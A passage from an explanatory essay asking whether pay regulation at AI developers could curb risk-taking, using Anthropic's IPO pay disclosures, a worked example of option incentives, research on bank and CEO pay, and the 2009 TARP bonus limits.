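# Can Regulating Pay at AI Developers Reduce Risk-Taking?

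## How are people at AI developers paid, and why might that encourage risk?

AI developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They pay their executives and much of their technical staff largely in equity, meaning shares in the employer or rights to shares. Pay regulation is law that governs how much a company may pay, in what form, when and on what conditions. Governments have regulated pay at banks, firms rescued with public money, utilities and government contractors.

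The case for extending bank pay rules to AI developers is that shareholders don't bear the full cost of the risks they take. Someone who holds shares gains when a new model sells well. If the model instead helps an attacker shut down a hospital's network, most of the damage falls on people who own no shares, and the shareholder can lose at most what the shares were worth. Economists call it risk-shifting when a decision-maker keeps the gains from a gamble while others bear part of the losses. Whether pay rules would reduce it is contested. People at AI developers may be less motivated by money than the argument assumes, companies may find ways around a rule, and a rule designed for banks may suit AI developers poorly.

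Whether pay encourages risk-taking depends largely on the financial stakes people hold in these companies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is by far the best documented case because it had to disclose its executives' pay before it could sell shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

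### Salary, options and RSUs at Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, received $17.96 million for 2025, according to Financial Express's account of the filing. His salary, the fixed cash part, was $654,167, less than 4% of the total. He also received $9.26 million in restricted stock units and $4.03 million in stock options. The remaining $4.01 million covered other benefits, chiefly $2.75 million for personal security and $1.15 million from a share buyback. These items account for the full total, so the package included no annual cash bonus, the variable payment for a year's results that has drawn most of the attention in banking. A bonus cap (a legal limit on variable pay, usually a multiple of fixed pay) would not limit a package like this unless the law counted equity as variable pay.

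A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price. Amodei received 992,500 options in June 2025 with an exercise price of $2.38. If the share trades at $83, each option yields $80.62. If the share falls below $2.38, he doesn't use the option, so its value can't fall below zero.

A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a company's promise to deliver a share once certain conditions are met. Amodei received 1,717,000 RSUs in the same month. He pays nothing for the shares, so an RSU keeps some value as long as the share does. Promised pay vests when it becomes the employee's own. His 2025 options vested monthly during the year. One-twelfth of the RSUs were due to vest on 20 February 2026 and the rest follow quarterly, which suggests a schedule of about three years.

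The RSUs would also vest only if the registration statement for the public offering took effect. Most of the staff's RSUs had the same condition and generally require four years of service as well, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Private companies often do this, partly because it spares staff a tax bill on shares they cannot yet sell. It also gave a large part of the workforce a personal reason to want the offering to happen on time, until it went through in November 2026. It is hard to say how this affected safety. Staff had a reason to be careful, because a serious accident in October could have sunk the offering. But they also had a reason to keep quiet if the next model seemed too dangerous to release, because announcing that might have hurt the offering too.

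Pay tables record equity at its estimated value on the day of the grant, which quickly becomes outdated at a fast-growing company. The RSUs and options that Amodei received in 2025 appear in the table at about $13.3 million, but they were worth roughly $222 million at the offering price of $83 a share.

The finance chief, Krishna Rao, is an even starker case. He earned $720,250 in 2025, nearly all of it salary, and received no new equity that year. His wealth came from options he received on joining in 2024, with an exercise price of $1.30. Financial Express put the grant at 14 million options, which matches the total in the filing: 5,756,350 exercisable at the end of 2025, 8,166,670 not yet exercisable and 76,980 exercised during the year. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*, a Reuters report, put it at 1.4 million. That is probably a count from before 17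 September 2026, when Anthropic split each common share into ten, as The Free Press Journal's *Here's How Much Anthropic's Seven Co-Founders Could Each Be Worth* describes. At $83 a share, the options Rao still held at the end of 2025 would yield about $1.1 billion.

Ordinary staff also hold a lot of equity. According to NDTV Profit, as of 30 June 2026 Anthropic had $23.7 billion of RSU expense still to recognise, on top of the $2.9 billion it would have recognised if the offering had closed that day. Before the listing, employees had few ways to turn their equity into cash. One was a buyback in 2025, in which people with at least two years at the company could sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Since the listing, a lockup, which is a contractual ban on early sales,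 has limited what they can sell. It lasts up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 for the co-founders, though other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic also forbids its executives to hedge their shares by buying protection against a fall in the price.

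### What the founders own, and what they have pledged

Annual pay is minor for Anthropic's seven co-founders compared with their shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 240 million shares for each of them. Each sold 3,378,378 shares (1.4% of the holding) in the offering, for about $280 million before fees. Amodei kept 237 million, or 3.2% of the Class A shares. His economic stake is smaller than 3.2% because options, RSUs and convertible notes will turn into more shares. The Tech Portal put Anthropic's value at about $1.5 trillion on this "fully diluted" basis at the offering price, which implies about 18 billion shares. Amodei's stake is about 1.3% of that total.

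At $83 a share, that 1.3% was worth $19.7 billion. On the second day of trading, the share price fell from $97.17 to $88.91, and his holding lost about $2 billion on paper, more than a hundred times his reported pay for 2025. Courtney Yu of Equilar, a firm that collects data on executive pay, told Reuters that founders who run their companies can typically live off the equity they already own and take little annual pay. A rule that covered only a company's annual awards would not affect these stakes.

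The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their personal equity. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and that the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. The Associated Press valued the pledged shares at $112 billion at the offering price.

If the founders keep the pledge, it somewhat weakens their incentive to take risks, because each founder's private gain from a higher share price drops by four-fifths. But a fifth of Amodei's shares is still worth nearly $4 billion. And because the pledge is in shares, the value of the gift rises and falls with the share price. A founder who cares about the eventual recipients therefore has just as much reason to want a high share price as one who wants the money for himself, and may feel less guilty about wanting it.

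The same goes for the rest of Anthropic's giving. About half the staff take part in an equity donation programme, and for each share that longer-serving employees pledge, the company donates three more. The company has also put 5% of its fully diluted shares into a public benefit fund, and its board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in value above a set baseline. These pay arrangements still reward a rising share price, although people who sign away most of a fortune may well be people who would weigh harm to strangers heavily whatever their pay.

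### Pay at other AI developers

In a Reuters comparison of 2025 pay, published in The Straits Times, Amodei's $18 million ranked above the pay of the heads of Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Amazon, and below that of the heads of Oracle and Nvidia. Such rankings are a poor guide to incentives. Sundar Pichai's reported pay at Alphabet was $10.9 million, of which $8.8 million was for his security. On another official measure, "compensation actually paid", which includes changes in the value of unvested shares, his pay was $213.9 million, about twenty times as much.

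The gap is widest for Elon Musk. SpaceX, which owns xAI, paid him $54,080 for 2025. It has also promised him restricted shares with extra voting power if the company's market value grows to $7.5 trillion and it puts a million people on Mars. SpaceX was worth about $1.77 trillion at the price of its own offering in June 2026, so its value would have to more than quadruple to meet the first target. Neither target measures harm to outsiders. The award pays nothing if the company's value stays where it is or the company collapses, so, taken alone, it makes a long shot at a huge gain look better than steady growth that stops short of the target. Musk's existing shares weaken this incentive, because he can lose what they are worth.

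Mark Zuckerberg draws a salary of $1 a year at Meta, and the rest of his financial reward comes from his stake of roughly 13% in the company. Meta also gives very large equity awards to people well below the top. In mid-2025, when Meta was hiring for its new AI laboratory, the press reported that some offers to individual researchers exceeded $100 million over several years, much of it in stock.

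Less is known about pay at OpenAI, which has not listed its shares and so publishes no pay tables like Anthropic's (a listing in 2027 is reportedly under consideration, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026)). For years it gave staff "profit participation units", claims on future profits that worked much like shares, and occasionally let them sell some to outside investors. One such sale in October 2025 totalled about $6.6 billion and valued the company at $500 billion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that he had no equity in the company, and he received none when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, though he has had small indirect interests through investment funds. Shareholdings therefore don't explain everything, since OpenAI's release decisions in those years were not driven by a large personal stake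 held by its chief executive. However, his colleagues and investors did hold such stakes, and a chief executive answers to both.

### When equity meets dissent

Equity can bear on risk in another way, by giving people who have noticed a danger a reason not to talk about it.

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an exit agreement with a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused, or who signed and then broke the promise, could lose vested equity, which is supposed to belong to the employee. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety concerns, declined to sign and expected to forfeit most of his family's wealth. After the report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents and that he was embarrassed by it. OpenAI then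 released former employees from the promise and told them it would not cancel their equity.

OpenAI apparently never carried out the threat, but the threat could still deter people who believed it, and they were the people best placed to tell outsiders about safety problems. This matters for the design of pay rules because malus and clawback are also powers to cancel or recover pay, and OpenAI's version served to protect the company from criticism.

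Unvested equity works more simply, because anyone who leaves early usually forfeits it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 before his equity had vested, and warned that AI could kill all humans, according to the broadcaster NDTV. The listing was then about ten weeks away. His departure is evidence that the prospect of the money does not keep everyone from leaving. It doesn't show how many colleagues with similar worries, if any, decided to wait for the vesting date, because the news doesn't cover people who stay for that reason.

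### A worked example

As a simplified example of the incentive, suppose one executive owns all of a company's shares, which are worth 100 in total. She can release a new model now or wait for more testing. Releasing it now has a 90% chance of going well and adding 20 to the value of the shares. It has a 10% chance of going badly, which would make the shares worthless and cause losses of 1,000 to people outside the company. If she waits, nothing changes.

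As a shareholder, she can expect from an early release

$$0.9 \times 20 - 0.1 \times 100 = 18 - 10 = 8.$$

She comes out ahead on average, so she releases. Now suppose that she holds options on those shares with an exercise price of 100. If the release goes well she can buy for 100 what is worth 120. If it goes badly she leaves the options unused and has lost nothing that she could have cashed in today:

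$$0.9 \times 20 - 0.1 \times 0 = 18.$$

The options more than double her expected gain, though the release itself is no better than before. The extra 10 is the loss that the shareholders now bear in her place. Society as a whole includes the shareholders and everyone else, so its expected result is the company's 8 less the expected harm to outsiders:

$$8 - 0.1 \times 1{,}000 = -92.$$

The probability of 0.1 is arbitrary, and nobody knows the real one. We can instead work out how likely a disaster would have to be before each party preferred to wait. If success yields a gain *G* and failure a loss *L*, releasing brings a net gain on average as long as the chance of failure is below *G*/(*G* + *L*).

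| Whose interests decide | Gain if it goes well | Loss if it goes badly | Expected result at a 10% chance of disaster | Release pays if the chance of disaster is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holder of options struck at 100 | 20 | 0 | +18 | 100% |
| Shareholder | 20 | 100 | +8 | 16.7% |
| Society as a whole | 20 | 1,100 | −92 | 1.8% |

An executive with options expects to gain from a release unless disaster is certain. Shareholders expect to gain only if the chance of disaster is below about 16.7%, and the public only if it is below about 1.8%. Replacing the executive's options with shares would therefore prevent releases with a risk above 16.7%, but not those with a risk between 1.8% and 16.7%, from which shareholders expect to gain and the public should expect to lose. Giving the executive more shares would not help either, because shares cannot fall below zero. Once the company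 is worthless, its owners lose no more from a harm of 1,000 than from a harm of 10.

The options in the example have an exercise price equal to the current share price. Rao's have an exercise price of $1.30 against an offering price of $83, so he has almost as much to lose as someone who owns the shares. On the scale of the example, his exercise price would be about 1.6 and his expected gain about 8.2, which makes his bet nearly the same as a shareholder's. Financial Express reports that Anthropic does not grant discounted options, so each new grant starts out roughly like the one in the example and becomes more like owning shares as the price rises. The asymmetry is greatest in new grants and in awards with a high target, such as Musk's.

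The example also assumes that outsiders gain nothing from the release. AI developers would object to that first, because they expect their models to speed up medicine and much else. If a successful early release were worth a little over 102 to outsiders, society would break even at the same 10% risk. The example also assumes that the executive cares only about her average financial outcome. An executive with her whole fortune in one company may well turn the gamble down because her fear of losing 100 outweighs her desire for another 20. She may also care about the people who would be hurt, or be one of them. Evidence is needed to show how much pay changes the risks that executives take in practice.

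### In line with shareholders, out of line with the public

Pay can give managers interests that conflict with shareholders', as it does for the option holder who would gamble the company on a coin toss. It can also align managers with shareholders when the interests of both conflict with the public's, as it does for the executive who owns the shares outright. Executive pay reforms usually aim to bring managers closer to shareholders, so a reform can fully achieve that aim without delaying a harmful release.

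The equity that Anthropic pays its executives rises and falls with shareholders' financial interests, which are only one of three things its directors must weigh. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* reports that the company delivers most of its executives' target pay in equity that vests over time, with the stated aims of keeping its leaders and aligning their incentives with long-term shareholder value. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and against its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

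A practical reason for this is that a share price is easy to observe, while a company's benefit to the public is much harder to measure than its profits. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* raises this difficulty and quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who said the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

Anthropic's clawback policy also focuses on investors. The company can recover executives' pay after a financial restatement, that is, after it corrects accounts that turned out to be wrong. This protects investors from managers who profit from false numbers. If a release injured thousands of people but the accounts were accurate, that trigger would not let the company recover any pay.

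Anthropic does treat equity as a source of bias in one case, that of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board. The trustees receive a flat $400,000 a year in cash, plus $25,000 for the chair. They may not own Anthropic shares, and their pay may not depend on the company's profits, as Financial Express reports in a separate article on the filing. Barring trustees from owning shares only makes sense if shares can sway their judgement. But Anthropic's outside directors, including those the trustees elect, will receive $325,000 a year in stock on top of $100,000 in cash, under a policy adopted in September 2026.

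### The forms a pay rule can take

Governments have a fairly small set of tools for changing these incentives, most of which have been used in other industries.

- A cap sets a maximum, either on total pay or on variable pay as a multiple of salary.
- Deferral holds back part of a person's pay for some years after the award, so that bad news has time to arrive.
- Malus cuts deferred pay before the company has paid it out, and clawback recovers pay that the person has already received. Both need a trigger, and the choice of trigger decides whom they protect.
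- Debt-like pay is a fixed sum that the company owes the executive later. The executive loses it if the firm fails and gets no more if the firm booms, so in the worked example it would gain nothing from the 20.
- Safety-linked pay depends on a measure of safety or on compliance with safety rules.
- Disclosure obliges a company to publish what it pays and on what terms, without limiting either. Anthropic's pay figures became public through a rule of this kind.

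## Does the way people are paid change the risks they take?

Regulating pay can make AI development safer only if pay influences what people decide. Economists have studied that question since the 1970s, mostly at banks and large listed companies. The evidence is fairly strong for loan officers, who lend more freely when each loan earns them money. It is less consistent for chief executives. One careful study found that new stock options made companies riskier, while another found that a steep fall in option grants had little effect on risk.

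### Gambling with borrowed money

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, asked why nobody runs a large company by putting in a little of their own money and borrowing the rest. They argued that lenders would not put $100 million into a firm whose owner had put in $10,000, because the owner would have a strong incentive to pick investments with a small chance of an enormous payoff. He would keep most of the gain if an investment succeeded, and the lenders would bear most of the loss if it failed.

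Suppose a firm owes its lenders a fixed sum *X* and turns out to be worth *V*. The lenders receive *X* if the firm is worth that much, and otherwise whatever there is. The owner receives

$$\max(V - X,\ 0).$$

This is the payoff of a stock option. The owner of an indebted company in effect holds a right to buy it back from its lenders at the price *X*. That right is worth more when *V* is more uncertain, even if the average of *V* stays the same.

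Here is a simple case with a debt of 80, in which each project has two equally likely outcomes.

| Project | What the firm ends up worth | Average value | Lenders' average share | Owner's average share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | 90 or 110 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Risky | 20 or 180 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Risky and wasteful | 0 or 160 | 80 | 40 | 40 |

If an owner promises the steady project, borrows the money and then switches to the risky one, he gains 30 at the lenders' expense. He would even choose the wasteful project, which destroys 20 of value on average, over the steady one, because his own share doubles.

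Jensen and Meckling thought lenders would come to expect the switch. Lenders who expect it will pay only 50 for the promise of 80 (leaving interest aside), so the owner bears the cost when he borrows. That gives him a reason to accept loan terms that restrict his ability to switch.

But this correction works only for people who can set terms before they are exposed to the risk. A hospital that loses its network to an attacker using a new AI model never negotiated with the developer, so it could not charge more for the risk.

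### Why aligning bankers with shareholders may not help

Banks are a hard case for the same reason. Governments insure deposits, so most depositors have little reason to ask what the bank does with their money. Banks also borrow far more heavily than most companies. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, found that shareholders' money, measured as tangible common equity, averaged 6.7% of assets at nearly a hundred large US banks at the end of 2006. At that average, a fall of about 7% in the value of a bank's assets would have wiped out the shareholders' stake, and a fall of 20% would have cost them no more.

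Bebchuk and Spamann (2010), in *Regulating Bankers' Pay*, applied this to executives. An executive who holds shares in such a bank, or options on them, has a highly leveraged bet on the bank's assets. She gains when the common shareholders do, but she bears none of the losses that exceed their stake and fall on bondholders, depositors and the government that guarantees the deposits.

After the 2008 crisis, most critics complained that bankers' pay rewarded short-term results. Bebchuk (2009) treats the leveraged bet as a separate problem, which would remain even if executives' pay perfectly matched the fortunes of long-term shareholders. In *Reducing Incentives for Risk-Taking*, Bebchuk and Spamann (2009) add that shareholders have no reason to make executives consider losses to bondholders, depositors, taxpayers and the wider economy. If that is right, giving shareholders more say over pay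 would not solve the problem, and could make it worse by helping them get the risk-taking they want.

Executives also have reasons to be cautious. A chief executive typically has much of his wealth and his whole career in one company, while a shareholder can spread her money over hundreds. Fahlenbrach and Stulz point out that a large shareholding may therefore make him more careful than shareholders would like. They also note that some banking businesses, such as derivatives trading, depend on a high credit rating, so a bank that takes on too much debt can lose customers long before it fails. We can't tell from theory alone whether these reasons for caution are stronger than the incentive to gamble.

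### The argument over 2008

The collapse of bank shares in 2007 and 2008 looked like a good test of whether pay affects risk-taking. Many commentators believed that executives had taken reckless risks because their pay let them gain a lot if the risks succeeded and lose little if they failed. For 95 banks, Fahlenbrach and Stulz compared what each chief executive stood to gain or lose at the end of 2006 with the return on the bank's shares from July 2007 to December 2008. If the collapse happened because chief executives' interests were poorly aligned with shareholders', the banks whose chief executives had the least at stake should have done worst.

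Banks did not do better when the chief executive had more money at stake in the share price. If anything, they did worse. The main measure was the dollar amount a chief executive gained when the shares rose by 1%, which was about $0.5 million for the median chief. A figure one standard deviation higher, or nearly five times as many dollars, was associated with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower. The return on equity, which is profit relative to the shareholders' money in the bank, was 10.5 points lower. The share results were similar when Fahlenbrach and Stulz left out the investment banks, so they were not due to the famous failures on Wall Street.

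This finding depends on how one measures a chief executive's stake. The percentage of the bank that the executive owned had no significant link to its share returns. Dollar stakes also tend to be larger at larger banks, and the study's control for size can't fully remove that effect. So the study is better evidence that aligning chief executives' interests more closely with shareholders' failed to protect banks than that it harmed them.

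Large cash bonuses did not predict worse returns either, once the study controlled for the banks' size and valuation, and neither did options. One possible reason for the result on options is that only 12% of those that chief executives had received before 2007 had an exercise price above the share price at the end of 2006. Most of the rest would have gained and lost value much like shares, as Krishna Rao's options at Anthropic do.

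The chief executives also lost an average of $31.5 million each on their own shares between the end of 2006 and the end of 2008, though the median loss was only $5.1 million. More than three-quarters of them reported no share sales, and a search found no hedges against a fall in the price. Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggest that the executives took risks they believed were good for shareholders, and that the risks turned out badly.

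Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, thought this kind of accounting started too late. They added up what the top five executives had taken out of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008, since 2000. The amounts below are in millions of January 2009 dollars and exclude salaries.

| | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
| --- | --- | --- |
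| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | 327 | 164 |
| Net proceeds from selling shares and options | 1,106 | 850 |
| Value of what they still held after the collapse | 29 | 0 |
| Less the value of their holdings in 2000 | −798 | −601 |
| Net gain | 664 | 413 |

Shareholders who held Lehman Brothers or Bear Stearns stock from 2000 to 2008 lost most of their money, while the people running the two firms came out well ahead. Richard Fuld, who ran Lehman, started the period with holdings of about $301 million and took out about $523 million. He is often cited as proof that bankers suffered with everyone else, because the shares he still held at the end had been worth $931 million at their peak. James Cayne of Bear Stearns came out only about $28 million ahead. The figures for both men exclude salary.

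Both firms made executives wait five years before they could sell an equity award. But most of these executives had been there long enough that they could sell an old award every year as a new one replaced it, so they always had a reason to care about the current year's share price. The firms' bonuses also depended on annual results, and neither firm recovered any of them when losses followed the record profits of earlier years.

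The study covers only two firms, both of which failed, so it can't show whether executives at banks that survived cashed out any less. Bebchuk and colleagues argue that the pay gave executives an incentive to take excessive risks, but they say this does not prove the incentive affected any decision. An executive who didn't see the danger would have behaved the same way under any pay scheme.

Both findings can be true, because Fahlenbrach and Stulz looked at what chief executives still had to lose at the end of 2006, while Bebchuk and colleagues looked at what two executive teams had already cashed out. An executive who still owns a fortune in shares on the day her firm collapses clearly did not expect the collapse that day. But she may have accepted a slightly higher chance of collapse every year for eight years, because in each good year she could cash out part of her gains and keep the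 money even if the firm later failed. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) compared the two interpretations using 14 of the largest US financial institutions and largely sided with Bebchuk and colleagues.

The effect of share-based pay depends heavily on whether investors can see the risk. If they can, the share price drops as soon as a bank takes a bad gamble, and an executive who sells early gains nothing from having taken it. Fahlenbrach and Stulz make roughly this argument against the claim that share-based pay encourages short-term thinking. If investors can't see the risk, the executive sells at a price that is too high and leaves the loss to whoever bought the shares. Even when investors can see every risk, the share price reflects only the harm that the company itself will have to pay for.

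Both sides' arguments in the dispute apply to Anthropic's co-founders. If an accident happened next year, they would keep the money they made by selling shares in the offering, but they still hold nearly all of their shares, which could lose value.

The crisis also can't settle whether Bebchuk and Spamann are right that shareholders themselves want banks to take too much risk. If they are right, banks whose chief executives' interests were closely aligned with shareholders' should do worse in a crash, which is roughly what Fahlenbrach and Stulz found. But the same pattern would appear if those executives had made reasonable bets and been unlucky. Share returns after a crash don't show how the odds looked beforehand, or how much of any loss the executives expected creditors and taxpayers to bear.

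### Chief executives and stock options

A deeper problem with comparing companies is that boards choose pay to suit the business. A young biotechnology firm grants more stock options than a water company, but it would be the riskier of the two under any pay plan. Bold managers may also look for jobs that pay in options. To find out how pay affects risk-taking, researchers need a change in pay that is unrelated to the company's prospects or its chief executive's character.

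The studies also need a kind of risk that shows up in the data every year. Those of chief executives therefore measure things like share price swings and company borrowing, and those of loan officers count bad loans. These are risks to the company, its investors and its lenders. More debt, for example, makes a company more likely to go bankrupt but doesn't make its product more dangerous. None of the studies measures harm to outsiders from a rare disaster, which is the main worry about AI developers.

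In theory, stock options could lead executives to take more risk or less. They reward wide swings in the share price, but a large grant also gives a cautious executive more to lose.

Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, tested this at large US companies. Many boards set a chief executive's option grants through plans that last several years. Under some plans, the executive receives options of the same value each year, and the value often jumps when a new plan starts. The timing of the jump depends on when the old plan ends, so it probably has little to do with how risky the company is that year. Under other plans, the executive receives the same number of options each year, so the value of the grant moves with the share price. Shue and Townsend used the part of that movement that came from the industry as a whole.

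They estimated that 10% more new options raised the volatility of the company's shares, meaning the size of their price swings, by 2.8% to 4.2%. If a company's volatility was 40% a year, it would rise to between 41.1% and 41.7%. That is a modest effect for one grant, though grants at a fast-growing company can change by far more than 10%. Most of the extra volatility came from extra borrowing, so the chief executives seem to have responded to their options largely through the company's finances rather than by launching riskier products.

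Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012), in *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking*, reached a different result by studying a change in accounting rules. Before 2005, a US company could usually grant options at the current share price without recording an expense. A new standard, FAS 123R, required companies to record the options' estimated value as an expense, but didn't change what options cost shareholders or how they rewarded managers. Companies cut their use of options sharply, and those facing the largest new expense tended to cut the most. Yet Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu found little evidence that companies then invested or borrowed more cautiously.

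The accounting change pushed a whole market away from options, roughly as a rule against them would, but risk hardly changed. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to regulate pay.

The two results may be compatible. Companies replaced many of the lost options with restricted shares, so chief executives still gained when the share price rose. They also kept the options they already had, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz note that existing holdings usually affect a chief executive's incentives more than any single year's grant. The accounting change affected all listed companies at about the same time, and the financial crisis followed soon afterwards, which makes a small fall in risk hard to detect. Shue and Townsend could compare companies whose plans renewed in different years, so their study is probably the better guide to how options affect an individual chief executive. The accounting study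 may still be more useful for predicting what happens when a government discourages options and lets companies choose the replacement.

*CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk* (Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn, 2013) is the study closest to the situation of an AI developer. It covers companies whose workers had been handling a chemical that the US government then listed as a cause of cancer. The companies suddenly faced the risk of very large claims for damages, through no recent decision of their own.

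Boards responded by reducing how much their managers stood to gain or lose from the share price. Managers with less of their pay in options, whose pay therefore rose less steeply with big gains, did more to protect the company. They tended to cut debt and research spending, build up cash, and buy businesses in other industries to spread the risk.

The result fits the theory that options encourage risk, but it is weaker evidence that options cause risk-taking than it may seem. Listing the chemical changed the companies' risk but did not randomly assign managers' pay, so a cautious board might have hired a cautious chief executive and also given him fewer options.

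All four of these managers' responses help a company survive a wave of lawsuits, but none protects workers from the chemical. An AI developer that reacted the same way might hold more cash and spread its business more widely without delaying its next model. If it cut research, the cuts might even include safety research.

### Loan officers and other staff

Much of the debate about pay focuses on chief executives, although other people make many of the decisions that create risk. In *Paying for Risk*, Sepe and Whitehead (2015) criticize the reforms after 2008 for concentrating on executives' pay in the belief that executives would then keep everyone else in line.

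Fahlenbrach and Stulz also looked at the four highest-paid executives below each bank's chief executive. They found no link between these executives' incentives and the bank's performance in the crisis. But those four were still senior managers with broad responsibilities. Better evidence comes from studies of loan officers, who have the much narrower job of deciding who gets a loan.

Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, ran an experiment with 209 loan officers from commercial banks in India. The officers judged real past loan applications whose outcomes the researchers already knew. The researchers varied how they paid the officers for these decisions. Some schemes paid a fee for every approved loan, while others paid well for each approved loan that was repaid and charged the officer for each one that went bad.

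The officers who stood to lose money on bad loans examined the applications more carefully and made more profitable decisions. This benefit shrank when the researchers delayed the payment or protected officers from losses. Officers on the more lenient schemes also rated the same loans as less risky than did officers whose pay depended on repayment. Although the officers were trained professionals, many with years of experience, their pay seems to have changed how risky a loan looked to them, or at least how risky they were willing to say it was.

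That should worry anyone who relies on a company's own staff to judge whether its product is safe. AI developers do much of their safety testing in-house, and an employee who would gain from a release may interpret an ambiguous test result more favorably than an outsider would. The experiment shows that money can shift a person's view of the risk while she keeps doing her job, perhaps honestly, though it doesn't show that this happens in AI safety testing.

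Experiments like this are limited because the officers were judging old applications for small sums, with no borrower present. Agarwal and Ben-David (2018), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied real lending at a large US bank. The bank moved some of its small-business loan officers from a fixed salary to pay that rose with the volume of loans they made, and kept others on salary for comparison.

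The officers on volume pay made about 31% more loans, and the loans were about 15% larger. Defaults rose by about 28%, so a default rate of 5%, for example, would have become 6.4%. Lending more normally leads to some extra defaults, and a bank might accept them if the additional good loans earned enough. But defaults were clearly higher under volume pay, and the difference is hard to attribute to the economy or the bank's general attitude to risk, because officers at the same bank had different pay at the same time.

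Loan officers respond much more clearly than chief executives, perhaps partly because they are easier to study. A bank makes thousands of loans but has only one chief executive. Their pay also works differently. A loan officer decides whether to approve a loan and receives the fee soon afterwards, while the value of a chief executive's shares depends on interest rates, competitors and market sentiment as well as on what he does.

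The staff of AI developers fall between the two. A safety tester may have real influence over whether a model is judged ready, much as a loan officer has over whether a loan is approved. But at a company worth more than a trillion dollars, very few of her decisions will noticeably change the value of her RSUs. The loan-officer studies would apply far more directly if she earned a bonus for getting the model out by a certain date. There is therefore better evidence for a rule against such bonuses than for a general limit on shares for staff.

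## What happened when governments limited pay at firms they rescued?

In February 2009 the US Congress banned most bonuses for the best-paid staff at companies that had taken public money in the financial crisis. At the seven companies that had received the most support, a Treasury official set each executive's pay and moved most of it into shares. Total pay for the people he covered fell by about half in the first year. But Bank of America and Citigroup left his control about two months after his first rulings, partly to escape them, and pay there soon rose again.

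Governments limit pay at rescued firms because voters resent funding bonuses for people whose firms failed, and because officials want the public's money back. Some also hope to stop executives from taking excessive risks again. The American limits had some success in easing voters' resentment and recovering public money, but there is little evidence that they reduced risk-taking.

### The bonus ban of February 2009

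Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) in October 2008 to rescue the financial system, and more than 700 institutions took money from its main scheme. The original law set general standards for executives' pay but did not ban bonuses. Public anger led to stricter limits, according to *The Special Master's Determinations for Executive Compensation of Companies Receiving Exceptional Assistance* (2012), a report by the programme's special inspector general (SIGTARP). In January 2009 New York's comptroller announced that Wall Street firms had paid staff in the city $18.4 billion in bonuses for 2008. President Obama called the bonuses shameful, and on 4 February he announced a $500,000 limit on salaries for top executives at the most heavily supported companies.

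Two weeks later, Congress passed a law that banned bonuses, retention awards and other incentive pay for as long as a company still owed the government. The law did not include that salary limit. Under the U.S. Code's *Executive compensation and corporate governance*, the number of people covered depended on how much aid the company had received.

| TARP money received | Employees who could not receive bonuses |
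| --- | --- |
| Under $25 million | The best-paid employee |
| $25 million to under $250 million | At least the five best-paid |
| $250 million to under $500 million | The top five executives and at least the next ten |
| $500 million or more | The top five executives and at least the next 20 |

The main exception was long-term restricted stock, which could make up no more than a third of a person's total annual pay and could not fully vest until the company had repaid the aid. An executive with a $600,000 salary could therefore receive at most $300,000 in restricted stock, though the law did not prevent the company from raising the salary.

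The new limits also covered companies that had taken aid under the older, looser terms, as Mondaq's *Stimulus Package Imposes Stringent Limits on Executive Compensation for TARP Participants* explains. But Congress exempted bonuses promised in contracts signed by 11 February 2009. It also told the Treasury, after consulting a company's regulator, to let the company repay at any time, even if it had not replaced the aid with other capital.

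The exemption caused trouble within weeks. In March the insurer AIG, which had received the largest rescue, paid $168 million in retention awards to about 400 people in its Financial Products unit, whose losses had helped bring the company down. Protesters picketed executives' homes, and AIG asked the staff to return half.

### How the Special Master set pay

In June 2009 the Treasury Department put the law into effect with its *TARP Standards for Compensation and Corporate Governance* (2009). The rule created a Special Master for pay, and the Treasury appointed Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer who had run the compensation fund for victims of the September 11 attacks. He had authority over pay at AIG, Bank of America, Citigroup, General Motors, Chrysler and two car lenders, GMAC (later Ally Financial) and Chrysler Financial. He set pay for each of the 25 best-paid people at each company and approved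 the general structure of pay for the next 75. Lucian Bebchuk, whose work on Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers was discussed earlier, was one of two academics who advised him.

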